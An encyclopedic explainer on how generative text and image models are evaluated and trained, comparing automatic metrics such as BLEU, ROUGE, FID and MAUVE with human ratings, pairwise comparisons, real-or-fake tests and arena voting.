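# Automatic metrics or human judgement: how generative models are evaluated and trained

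## What metrics and human judgements measure

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or code, usually on request, after training on a large body of examples. Researchers score the quality of its outputs in two main ways. They can run an automatic metric, a fixed formula or program that scores outputs without asking anyone's opinion, or they can collect human judgements, such as ratings or choices between two outputs. Either kind of score can also be used to train the model, and much of the dispute over metrics and human judgement concerns this use.

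Generated output is hard to score because there is no single correct answer to compare it with. A program that reads handwritten digits is right or wrong about each digit, so its errors can be counted. But a sentence has many correct translations, which differ in word choice and order, and a request for a picture of a harbour has countless good answers. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, concluded that translation has no single gold standard and that people's collective judgement is therefore the standard. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, still found no standard way to assess generated text and called this a serious bottleneck for the field.

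### Why formulas took over

Human evaluation was slow and expensive. Papineni, who worked on machine translation at IBM, described developers who had to test their systems constantly to separate good ideas from bad ones, and who could not wait for a panel of judges each time. The panel's judgements of one system also could not be reused to score the next. Lin wrote in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a series of shared tests for summarisation programs, would take more than 3,000 hours of human effort.

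IBM's metric BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") still requires human labour. Professional translators first write one or more reference outputs, and the metric compares the machine's version with them. Every later evaluation uses the same references, so scoring a new system takes seconds. Papineni presented the formula as a predictor of human judgement rather than a rival to it, and measured its worth by how closely its scores correlated with people's.

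A metric of this sort is a proxy, meaning a quantity that researchers measure or optimise in place of the one they want. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes similarity to a reference as a proxy for quality. Human judgement can also be a proxy. For example, when an annotator (a person who gives judgements for a study) rates the translation of a medicine leaflet, the rating stands in for how well the translation serves the patient who has to follow it.

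### Word overlap: BLEU and ROUGE

The simplest way to compare a text with a reference is to calculate single-word precision, the share of the text's words that also occur in the reference. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the text "the cat sat under the mat" scores 5 out of 6, even though it puts the cat in the wrong place. The text "a feline was sitting on the rug" is nearly right but scores only 2 out of 7, because only "on" and "the" match.

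Besides single-word precision, BLEU counts matching runs of two, three and four words, called n-grams, where n is the length of the run. Papineni reasoned that single words show whether the translation carries over the content (adequacy), while longer runs show whether it reads like good English (fluency). The counts for the two candidates are as follows:

| Candidate | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four |
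|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat under the mat | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| a feline was sitting on the rug | 2 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

Matching longer runs of words lowers a paraphrase's score more than matching single words does, because one changed word prevents a match for every run that contains it. Including longer runs therefore does not correct the better translation's low score.

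BLEU also limits the credit for repetition. Without a limit, "the the the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against the reference. BLEU therefore counts a word at most as often as it occurs in a reference, which here is twice, and the precision falls to 2 of 6. A brevity penalty deals with candidates that are too short. The two words "the cat" match the reference perfectly but leave out most of it. If the candidate has $c$ words and the reference $r$, and $c$ is smaller than $r$, the penalty multiplies the score by $e^{1-r/c}$. For "the cat" this is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. Papineni likened the penalty to a cheating detector. The whole formula is

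$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $BP$ is the brevity penalty (1 for candidates that are long enough) and $p_n$ is the precision for runs of $n$ words. Because the four precisions multiply, a single zero makes the product zero, and both of the cat sentences would get a BLEU score of 0 if each stood alone. Researchers avoid this by adding up the counts over a whole test set before they calculate the precisions. BLEU is for that reason a measure of systems more than of sentences.

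More references help only partly. If a second translator had written "a cat was sitting on the mat", the feline sentence would match in 5 of 7 words instead of 2, but the sentence with the misplaced cat would still match in 5 of 6 and so score higher.

ROUGE, which Lin devised for summaries, measures recall, or how much of the reference appears in the candidate, whereas BLEU measures precision. ROUGE-N is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. Recall suits summarisation, where a common fault is leaving out something important.

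Scores based on runs of two words can also miss changes in word order that reverse the meaning. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have opposite meanings but get the same score, since each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. A variant named ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The first sentence shares three words in order with the reference ("police", "the", "gunman") and scores 3/4, while the second shares two and scores 2/4. This only partly fixes the problem, because "the gunman police killed" also scores 2/4, as ROUGE-L counts either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

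### Image metrics: the Inception Score, FID and CLIPScore

Metrics for generated images usually run the images through a neural network already trained to recognise objects, then compute statistics on its outputs. Comparing images pixel by pixel would be useless, because a good new picture of a dog need not resemble any particular photograph of one.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed the Inception Score. For each generated image $x$, the Inception classifier gives a probability $p(y|x)$ to each label $y$, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". The score is $\exp(\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)))$, where the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is high when the classifier gives one label a high probability for each image and the labels vary widely across the whole set.

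That calculation doesn't use real images. A generator could reach the maximum score by producing one convincing picture for each label, over and over. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) identified the lack of comparison with real images as the score's drawback and introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which makes that comparison.

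To compute FID, a researcher takes a set of real images and a set of generated ones and runs both through the Inception network. Instead of the final labels the researcher keeps the features, which are the 2,048 numbers that the network produces just before it decides on a label. Each set of images becomes a cloud of points in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The next step is to summarise each cloud as a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, which takes only a mean $\mu$ (where the cloud is centred) and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (how widely the features spread and how they vary together). FID is the distance between the two Gaussians:

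$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_g) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_r) - 2\,\text{Tr}\big(\sqrt{\Sigma_g \Sigma_r}\big)$$

Here $r$ stands for real, $g$ for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and 0 means the two Gaussians are identical.

The formula is easier to follow with one feature instead of 2,048, because it reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A's outputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so they are a little off-centre but as varied as the real data, and its score is $0.5^2 + 0^2 = 0.25$. Model B's outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, so its score is $0^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.36$. B scores worse because its outputs vary too little. Each one looks typical of the real data, so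 the problem is visible only when many outputs are viewed together.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging images. They added noise, blurred the pictures, pasted black rectangles over them, swirled them, and mixed unrelated photographs into a set of celebrity faces. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in every case, which is good evidence that it registers damage. Ranking two competent models as people would is harder, and *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports that both FID and the Inception Score do poorly at it.

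Neither score takes into account what the user asked for. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the metric of the same name to judge image captions by measuring how well a picture and a text match. A network named CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or 0 if the cosine is negative. The score ranges from 0 to 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025) and needs no reference output.

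### Forms of human judgement

Researchers who ask people have to decide what to ask. One recorded answer is an annotation, and most annotations take one of four forms.

In a rating, the annotator scores one output on a scale, say from 1 to 5, either for overall quality or for a single property such as fluency. Ratings are easy to average, but one annotator's 3 may be another's 4. A pairwise comparison needs no scale, because the annotator only says which of two outputs is better, but it does not show whether either output is good.

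Error marking takes more work, but it shows where a model fails as well as how often. The annotator marks each mistake in the output and notes its type and severity. The researchers then add up penalties, which are larger for a mistranslated dosage than for a missing comma.

The real-or-fake test, common for images, measures whether people can tell a model's output from real examples, not how good the output is. Salimans and colleagues ran such a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They reported some results as a human error rate, the share of images, real and generated, that people misclassified. For small colour photographs, the rate was 21.3%. For handwritten digits, annotators were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, an error rate of 47.6%. Guessing would give 50%.

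Those figures depend on the annotators as well as on the model. Salimans and colleagues found that results changed drastically when they gave annotators feedback on their mistakes, because the annotators learned what to look for and caught more of the fakes. Unlike FID, the test also can't detect when a model keeps producing much the same picture, because annotators look at one image at a time. Model B from the example above might therefore do very well.

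### From comparisons to scores

A pile of pairwise comparisons is not yet a ranking. Counting wins is unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents, and in a large study most pairs of models may never meet at all. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every model $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ to $j$ at

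$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

Researchers then find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so they can set one model's score to 0 and measure the others relative to it.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 75 of 100. Odds of three to one correspond to a score difference of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). If C scores 0, then B scores 1.1 and A scores 2.2, and the formula predicts that people would prefer A to C nine times in ten, although nobody has compared the two. This prediction depends on the assumption that quality can be measured on a single scale. If annotators preferred C to A, perhaps because C is funnier and they care about humour only when the other answer is dull, no set of scores could reproduce all three results.

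The same formula works for single outputs instead of whole models. This version is the usual basis for a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict how people would score a new output.

### Measuring agreement

Papineni tested metrics by how well they correlated with human judgement, and later work has done the same. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how close two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line when plotted against each other. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their size. It ranges from 1, when two rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

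The two common rank correlations, Kendall's and Spearman's, count disagreement differently. Suppose people rank four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D. Kendall's correlation compares every pair of models. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one (B and C), so the correlation is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. Spearman's correlation uses how far each model moves between the rankings, and gives 0.8. A reader needs to know which of the two a reported "correlation of 0.8" refers to.

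The level at which the correlation is computed matters even more. System-level agreement is agreement on the ranking of whole models, after averaging each model's scores. Item-level agreement is agreement on single outputs. A metric can have perfect system-level agreement with people and still fail at item level. Suppose people give three outputs of model P scores of 5, 4 and 3, and three outputs of model Q scores of 3, 2 and 1. A metric gives the same outputs 3, 4 and 5 for P, and 1, 2 and 3 for Q. Both people and the metric give P an average of 4 and Q an average of 2, so they agree perfectly at system level, but within each model the metric reverses the human ranking of the outputs.

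Averaging has this effect because errors on single outputs can cancel. This helps when the goal is only to find the better model, but a high system-level correlation is little evidence of how well a metric scores any one output. The correlation may also rest on few data points. When Lin tested ROUGE on single-document summaries from the 2001 conference, people had judged 149 summaries from each system, but the correlation was calculated from the averages of 12 systems, so it had 12 points. FID and the Inception Score cannot score a single image, so only system-level agreement exists for them.

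### Two uses of a score

A score can be used to compare finished models. The metric or the annotators rank the models by their outputs, and the ranking doesn't change those outputs. For this purpose, it is enough for the metric to agree with human judgements at the system level.

A score can also be used to train a model, by repeatedly adjusting the model so that its outputs score higher. Ito and colleagues list this use, under reinforcement learning, among the uses of metrics that work without references. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. Their survey also mentions two milder uses, picking the best of several candidate outputs and filtering poor examples out of the training data. All three uses act on single outputs, so they require item-level agreement, which a metric that ranks models very well may lack.

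A metric used for training must also remain reliable when a model is optimised to raise it. Researchers check its correlation with human judgements on model outputs that were not made to score well on it. Training moves a model towards whatever raises the score, including outputs unlike any the researchers checked. The string of repeated "the"s is an example. No translator would write it, but a program that maximised plain single-word precision could quickly arrive at it. In 2016, Salimans and colleagues found that the Inception Score worked well for evaluation, but they had less success when they trained with a closely related objective. They did not explain why, so their remark shows only that success at evaluation need not carry over to training.

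Researchers hold four main positions on who or what should score a generative model's outputs. Defenders of automatic metrics argue that a fixed formula is cheap, repeatable, and accurate enough for developers to tell whether a change has helped. Advocates of human evaluation reply that the outputs are for people, and that only people can say whether they are any good. Others want human judgement used in the training itself, because they think a model should learn what people prefer rather than only be graded on it afterwards. The newest proposal is to use AI judges, language or vision-language models that assess outputs in place of a person, in the hope of getting close to human judgement for little more than an automatic metric costs.

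## The case for automatic metrics

Supporters of automatic metrics begin with speed and cost, the reasons Papineni gave for BLEU. A team that trains 50 versions of a translation system can use a metric to compare them all overnight. It can also score each version at every step of training and notice early when a run goes wrong. Human evaluation with 500 judgements per version would require 25,000 judgements. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, argue that this saving makes it easier to develop models quickly and choose their settings. Researchers have relied heavily on automatic metrics. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) cites a count in which up to 60% of text generation research from 2012 to 2015 used them.

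A metric is also repeatable. Two laboratories that run the same program on the same outputs get the same number, whereas annotators tire, change their standards and differ from one study to the next. Salimans and colleagues' annotators, for example, caught more fakes once they had feedback on their mistakes. But the laboratories must also use the same settings, including the number of images, which affects FID. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows this by comparing two samples of real images from the same collection. The score should be 0, but it was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each sample and 1.99 with 25,000. A laboratory that used the larger sample would therefore report a much better score for the same model.

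### Bias and variance

Automatic metrics cost little, and Wei and Jia (2021) argue in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that they are sometimes also more accurate than people at ranking models. They define a model's true quality as the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of human judgements. Every real evaluation estimates that average, and its error can come from variance or bias. Variance is how much the result would change if researchers repeated the evaluation with other outputs and other annotators, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the error that would remain in an unlimited sample.

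Human ratings have no bias under this definition, but the average of a few hundred ratings has high variance. A metric is biased because word overlap is not the same as quality, but its average score has low variance because it can score thousands of outputs for almost no money. When the aim is to find the better of two models, only the difference between their scores matters, so a bias that raises both scores equally does not affect the comparison.

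Suppose model A is truly 1 point better than model B on a 100-point scale, and single human ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 ratings per model, the standard error of the measured difference is $25\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 3.5 points, so the average ratings will favor the wrong model 39% of the time. Suppose also that an automatic metric scores A half a point higher than B on average, with a standard error of 0.2. It underestimates the difference, but it ranks the wrong model first in fewer than 1% of tests. If its bias were larger, so that it scored B half a point higher on average, it would rank the wrong model first in more than 99% of tests, and a bigger test set would make that error even more likely. Collecting more human ratings makes errors less likely, and with 10,000 per model, the average ratings would favor the wrong model about 0.2% of the time.

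To find out which case is typical, Wei and Jia used four years of results from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. The data covered 261 systems that translated into English, with at least 1,300 human ratings each, and gave 1,324 pairs of systems to compare. They resampled the ratings and translations thousands of times to estimate how much of each metric's error came from bias. BLEU's bias led to the wrong choice in 12.7% of pairs. The figure was 8.6% for BERTScore, which compares words by the vectors that a language model assigns to them. Human evaluation with all the ratings was the most accurate method, with the wrong choice in 4.7% of pairs, but its error rose with fewer ratings, and at about 600 per system it was no more accurate than BERTScore.

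More careful annotators would help less than one might expect. The variance of a rating $H$ of an output $x$ has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(H) = \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[H|x]) + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(H|x)]$$

The right-hand term comes from disagreement about the same output. A perfect annotator, who always gave the average of the ratings everyone would give, would remove it. The other term would remain, because a system translates some sentences better than others and the annotator rates only a sample of them. Wei and Jia calculated that even perfect annotators would have to give at least 10,000 ratings to detect a 1-point difference reliably. In the 2019 competition, the top five Chinese–English systems were within 3 points of each other.

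They also mention a case from 2020 in which the human evaluation of two translation systems contradicted most metrics, but a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics, as one would expect if the first result was a chance error. Their evidence is weaker for close pairs in general. BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference in over half of the pairs where human ratings did not, but significance only means that the metric would probably rank the two systems the same way on new sentences, even if that ranking was wrong.

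The argument fails when the bias is large. On 136 pairs of summarisation systems, bias led metrics to choose the wrong system in 29% to 38% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERTScore's error rate was 8.6% in translation but 33.8% in summarisation, so a metric that does well on one task may do badly on another. The argument also assumes that human ratings are unbiased. Wei and Jia concede that rankings can change with the question annotators are asked, and that professional linguists notice faults that crowdworkers miss. If the crowdworkers' ratings were biased, the comparison could shift in either direction.

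A metric's low variance is not an advantage when judging a single output, because it comes from averaging over many outputs. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found that metrics had a low correlation with human judgements on single sentences. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* found the same, but also found metrics reliable for comparing whole systems and useful for finding inputs that a system handles badly.

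### What viewers of single images miss

More ratings reduce variance, but they cannot reveal a fault that no single output shows, such as repetition across outputs, which real-or-fake tests miss. This is the other main argument for metrics. Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) provide a good example of it in *HYPE*, although they argue for human evaluation.

They tested StyleGAN, a face generator, with and without truncation. StyleGAN converts random numbers into a list of values that determines the face. Truncation moves this list towards the average list before the generator draws the face. The factor was 0.7, which keeps 70% of each list's distance from the average. A factor of 0 would produce the same average face every time. Faces near the average tend to look more convincing because the training data contained many like them, but truncation also makes unusual faces rarer.

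People misclassified 27.6% of images in the test of the truncated version and 19.0% in the test without truncation. The FID ranking was the opposite, with 13.8 for the truncated version and a better 4.4 without truncation. Both rankings can be right, because the human error rate depends on how real a typical face looks, while FID also rises when the faces vary less than real people do, as in the earlier one-feature example. The truncated version therefore suits someone who needs one portrait for a brochure, but probably not someone who needs 50,000 faces to test a face-recognition system.

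Zhou and colleagues accept much of this. Their test does not measure diversity, and they suggest an automatic score for it, though they note that annotators may notice similarities between images. In a different human test, people could look at many faces at once on a page. They would easily notice gross repetition, but would be much less likely to notice that a model draws too few people over seventy.

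Copying is harder still for people to detect. A face copied from the training data is a photograph of a real person, so it should pass as real as often as any other photograph, and no annotator can remember the 70,000 faces in StyleGAN's training set. A program can compare every output with all of them. FID does not do this, and a model that reproduced its whole training set would get a nearly perfect score. In a related test, Chen replaced up to half of the features from a set of real images with slightly altered duplicates, then restored the original mean and covariance. FID uses only the mean and covariance, so it stayed almost unchanged however many duplicates the set contained. Copying is therefore a reason to use a program, but not FID, the most common one.

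### Separate scores for fidelity and diversity

A poor FID does not show whether the images look wrong or vary too little, so researchers have developed pairs of metrics, one for fidelity (how realistic the outputs are) and one for diversity (how much of the real data's variety they include). *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) gives the usual definitions. Each image becomes a point in a feature space, as for FID, and each real image gets a neighbourhood that reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest real image. Precision, which measures fidelity, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one such neighbourhood. Recall, which measures diversity, swaps the roles of real and generated images, giving the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's neighbourhood. Two later variants keep the neighbourhoods around real images. Density counts how many of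 these neighbourhoods each generated image falls into, and coverage is the share of them that contain at least one generated image.

Chen used these scores to follow truncation in StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of the same generator:

| Truncation factor | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no truncation) | 5.97 | 0.817 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 6.97 | 0.876 | 0.698 |
| 0.7 | 22.13 | 0.931 | 0.506 |
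| 0.5 | 57.89 | 0.963 | 0.221 |

As truncation increases, precision improves and recall falls sharply, while FID, which combines the two changes into one number, gets worse. These scores compare the generator's truncated output with its own untruncated output rather than with photographs. This isolates the effect of truncation, but it means that precision measures only how typical each face is. When Zhou and colleagues compared StyleGAN's faces with real ones, an earlier form of precision was slightly lower with truncation (0.976, against 0.983 without it), even though people noticed a gain in realism.

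MAUVE applies the same distinction to text. A model can write text that people would not, and it can fail to write text that people do. Pillutla and colleagues convert passages into vectors with a language model, sort the vectors into clusters, and compare how human and machine passages are distributed over the clusters. They combine the human distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$ into mixtures $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, then calculate the KL divergence of $P$ and of $Q$ from each mixture. The pairs of values trace a curve that shows the trade-off between the two errors. The MAUVE score is the area under a rescaled version of this curve, so, like FID, it combines both errors into a single number.

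Metrics based on nearest neighbours can also fail in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a few points, known as hubs, are the nearest neighbours of many others, while many points are the nearest neighbour of none. One generated hub can then seem to cover many real images that it does not resemble. Salvy and colleagues tested the standard metrics on real and generated sets that did not overlap, so every score should have been 0. In high dimensions, none of the metrics gave that result. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Räisä and colleagues, in which every existing fidelity or diversity metric failed at least 40% of the criteria. To correct for hubs, Salvy and colleagues rescale the distance between two points by how crowded the space around each point is. They report that this fixes the failures due to hubs and improves agreement with human judgement.

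### Metrics proposed in 2026

FID uses only the mean and covariance of image features. Chen started with random noise and adjusted the pixels of 512 images until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs.

Chen's alternative, ZID, pools real and generated images and measures how similar the images within each set are to each other. If the generated images are more alike than the real ones, the model's output varies too little, and if they are less alike, its output varies too much. Unlike FID, ZID shows which of these is the case, and it also gives an overall score for the difference between the sets. To show whether the difference could be due to chance, it calculates how often randomly relabelling the images as real or generated would produce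 an equally high score.

Chen validated ZID without human ratings, by altering the features of real images in known ways. In 100 comparisons between a mild and a severe loss of variety, ZID gave the severe case the worse score every time, while FID did so 27 times. FID still detected other faults well. When two of ten image classes were missing, it detected the loss in 93% of trials, compared with 85% for ZID.

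*CADMA* (2026) addresses a fault in coverage, which counts a real image as covered even if it shares its only generated neighbour with many other real images. Suppose the real data consists of five cats and five dogs, each animal's neighbourhood contains all the others of its kind, and a model generates nine cats and one dog. Coverage is 10 out of 10, because the one generated dog falls into all five real dogs' neighbourhoods. CADMA instead pairs real images with generated ones, using each image at most once. This gives six pairs, five of cats and one of dogs, so the score is 0.6. The four unmatched real dogs give a score of 0.4 for mode dropping, used here to mean producing too little of something, and the four surplus generated cats give 0.4 for mode collapse, or producing too much of something.

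The researchers again validated CADMA on cases with a known answer. In one test, they took two sets of real images with ten classes each and treated one set as if a model had generated it. They then gradually replaced that set's images from nine of the classes with images from the tenth, so that true coverage fell steadily from 1 towards 0.1. Over four tests of this kind, CADMA's average error was 0.027, compared with 0.035 for the next best metric and 0.209 for the ordinary coverage metric. When the researchers applied CADMA to a real generator, they found that the generator made too many red cars and failed to produce old-style aircraft and roosters.

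Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, object to the features themselves, because a network that learns to recognise dogs learns to ignore blur and odd textures, which people notice in a bad picture. They instead use a program that compresses each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096 and must keep such details to rebuild the image. Their metric, Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD), compares how often each code, and each pair of neighbouring codes, occurs in real and generated images. It stabilises with about 1,000 images, while FID needs over 10,000.

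CHD's validation used human ratings. Across six models, its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.829 and FID's was 0.771, a gap that could come from two neighbouring models swapping places in a ranking. The result is more convincing on another dataset, with nine models and a set of real images, where CHD's correlation was 0.867 and FID's was 0.648.

### Validation with and without people

Critics reply that most of these repairs still depend on human judgement. CHD's main evidence is its agreement with human ratings, and agreement with people is part of the evidence for MAUVE and for the correction for hubs. Jia and colleagues also propose a score for single images, which they train on artificially damaged pictures without human labels. But they chose one constant in its formula by testing which value agreed best with human ratings. Even *CADMA* uses an image encoder that the researchers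 selected partly because earlier work had found it closer to human perception, and they warn against treating the metric as a full replacement for human inspection. Wei and Jia also treat a metric's bias as its departure from the average human rating. Critics say that if people are the standard each time, a metric is at best a cheap way to predict what people would say.

Defenders of automatic metrics can accept this for realism and still deny it for diversity. Removing nine-tenths of the classes from a set of images reduces its coverage, whatever annotators think of the remaining images. Such tests have a right answer by construction, and Chen's and CADMA's main results come from them. If a metric needs human ratings to validate it, its developers can collect them once, and later users pay only for computing time. Wei and Jia suggest that if researchers could estimate a metric's bias reliably,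 they could skip human evaluation where the bias was small.

The constructed tests support only the defenders' claim that a program can measure lost variety without human judges. They do not show how much lost variety a gain in realism is worth, so they cannot determine which version of StyleGAN is better. They also use artificial faults, and a new generator may fail in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

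## The case for judging by people

How much variety a face generator should give up for realism depends on what people want the faces for, and no formula contains that information. Advocates of human evaluation think the same is true of generated output in general. They argue that people read, watch or listen to what a model produces, so an output is good if it is good for them. On this view, a metric is trustworthy only if it matches human judgement, and researchers came to trust BLEU because its scores correlated with people's. Advocates therefore conclude that when a metric and people disagree about an output, the metric is wrong.

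The conclusion holds only if enough people give ratings and the disagreement concerns something they can see. Wei and Jia showed that with a few hundred ratings, the wrong model can rank first by chance. Annotators who look at one image at a time cannot see a loss of variety across a model's images.

An opponent who accepts all this can still reject the starting point, because "good for people" has two meanings. The purpose of an output may be to win people's approval or to produce some result in the world. A limerick that makes its readers laugh has succeeded, and a formula that scores it as unfunny is wrong. But a patient may find a medicine leaflet clear and pleasant and then take twice the right dose. If the leaflet's purpose is to get patients to take the right dose, a program that checks its doses against the prescription can be right even when every reader disagrees.

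### Whose judgement, and about what

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Cisco researchers Kraus and Kroll (2025) defend a narrower claim that avoids most of this difficulty. They argue that when end users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and evaluate the model on data that represent those users' preferences. Their examples are detecting toxic language and picking out the main points of a text for a summary. A meeting summary has failed if the people who rely on it think it missed the main point, even if its ROUGE score is high. The claim also implies that the intended users should be the judges, so a hospital that buys a summariser for its nurses should have nurses evaluate it.

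How much the annotators' disagreement matters depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll use a scale of three kinds of task, which they take from a 1999 paper on content analysis by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein:

| Kind of task | Example | What disagreement usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest content, which anyone can observe on the surface | Counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document | Someone made a mistake |
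| Latent pattern content, which guidelines can define well but which has ambiguous cases | Saying what an unclear picture shows | A mistake or a real ambiguity |
| Latent projective content, for which annotators draw on their own experience and beliefs | Identifying sexist language | The annotators differ, though some also make mistakes |

Kraus and Kroll call disagreement noise when it hides the true answer and signal when it reflects real differences between people. Researchers can reduce noise with clearer instructions, practice rounds and shorter tasks, then settle what remains by majority vote. When disagreement is signal, a majority vote destroys information. If 60 of 100 users call a remark sexist, a majority vote labels it "sexist", and a classifier that is 99% sure of that label scores well. Kraus and Kroll would keep the 60–40 split and measure how far the classifier's probabilities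 are from it, so a classifier that gives 60% would do better.

Forcing agreement on a subjective task can make the results worse. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by violence and focused on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

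Kraus and Kroll applied their method to two classifiers that a company was considering as filters for a question-answering assistant. The classifiers gave the same label to 87% of 7,795 human-written questions on controversial or value-laden subjects, but both left most questions unflagged, so chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement. The stricter classifier flagged 988 questions that the lenient one let through. The researchers showed 50 of these to 80 people chosen to resemble the assistant's users and asked whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. The responses leaned towards yes, so the researchers recommended the stricter classifier.

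The study is a weak test of what users want, because the participants never said whether the assistant should refuse these questions. Someone can see that a question about the death penalty calls for a value judgement and still want an answer. The analysis also lost some of the signal that the method is meant to keep, because the researchers scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 2 and "no" as 3 and then averaged the scores. An average of 2 could mean everyone was unsure, or half said yes and half said no. The second is plausible because agreement among the participants was low (0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

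### Real-or-fake tests under controlled conditions

Critics of human evaluation complain that each laboratory improvises its own test. Zhou and colleagues designed HYPE, a human test of realism, to answer this complaint. They required the test to be grounded in the science of perception and efficient in time and money. It also had to be reliable, so that a repeat with other evaluators would give nearly the same score, and the scores of different models had to differ by more than chance would explain.

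The timed version comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive stimuli. An image flashes for 500 milliseconds at first, followed by a rapid series of distorted patterns that wipe out any afterimage. The evaluator then says whether the image was real or fake and learns the right answer. If the evaluator keeps answering correctly, the program shortens the next exposure, and after a mistake it lengthens it, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Over 150 images, half of them generated, the exposure settles near the shortest time at which the evaluator can reliably tell real from fake. Each evaluator completes three such series, and a model scores higher if people need longer to recognize its images as fake.

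In the untimed version each evaluator sees 50 real and 50 generated images, knows that the split is even, and can take as long as necessary. The score is the human error rate over all 100. This takes about 10 minutes instead of an hour. On small pictures of celebrities, 64 pixels wide, Zhou and colleagues got the same ranking from both versions, except that the timed one could not separate the two worst models:

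| Model | Timed test | Untimed test |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms | 3.8% |

People spotted the fakes of BEGAN and WGAN-GP at the shortest exposure the test allowed, so these models' timed scores could go no lower. StyleGAN's 50.7% combines the 62.2% of its fakes that evaluators took for real with the 39.3% of real photographs they took for fakes. They therefore judged the generated faces real slightly more often than the real ones. The small size of the pictures probably helped. With another set of faces, 1,024 pixels wide, truncated StyleGAN scored the 27.6% mentioned earlier.

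Thirty evaluators took part in each test. To check reliability, Zhou and colleagues drew 10,000 random groups of 30 from them, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score for each group. StyleGAN's original score was 50.7%, and 95% of its recalculated scores lay between 48.2% and 53.1%.

Evaluators first had to pass a qualification task with 100 images by correctly classifying at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes. The fakes came from several generators so that nobody could qualify by learning one model's quirks. Someone who guessed would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing. The task excludes careless people, but also careful people who are bad at spotting fakes. HYPE therefore measures whether discerning viewers can tell a model's typical output from a photograph. The public might be easier to fool, so a disinformation researcher would want a sample that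 includes people who fail the task. HYPE also doesn't check whether an image matches a request, so a perfectly realistic portrait of the wrong person could still score well.

### Arena voting

Chatbot users know they are talking to a machine and want a good answer, so there is little point in asking them whether a response is real or fake. In arena voting, they judge which of two answers is better. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie before seeing the models' names. Anonymity matters because people may favour an answer if they know it comes from a famous laboratory.

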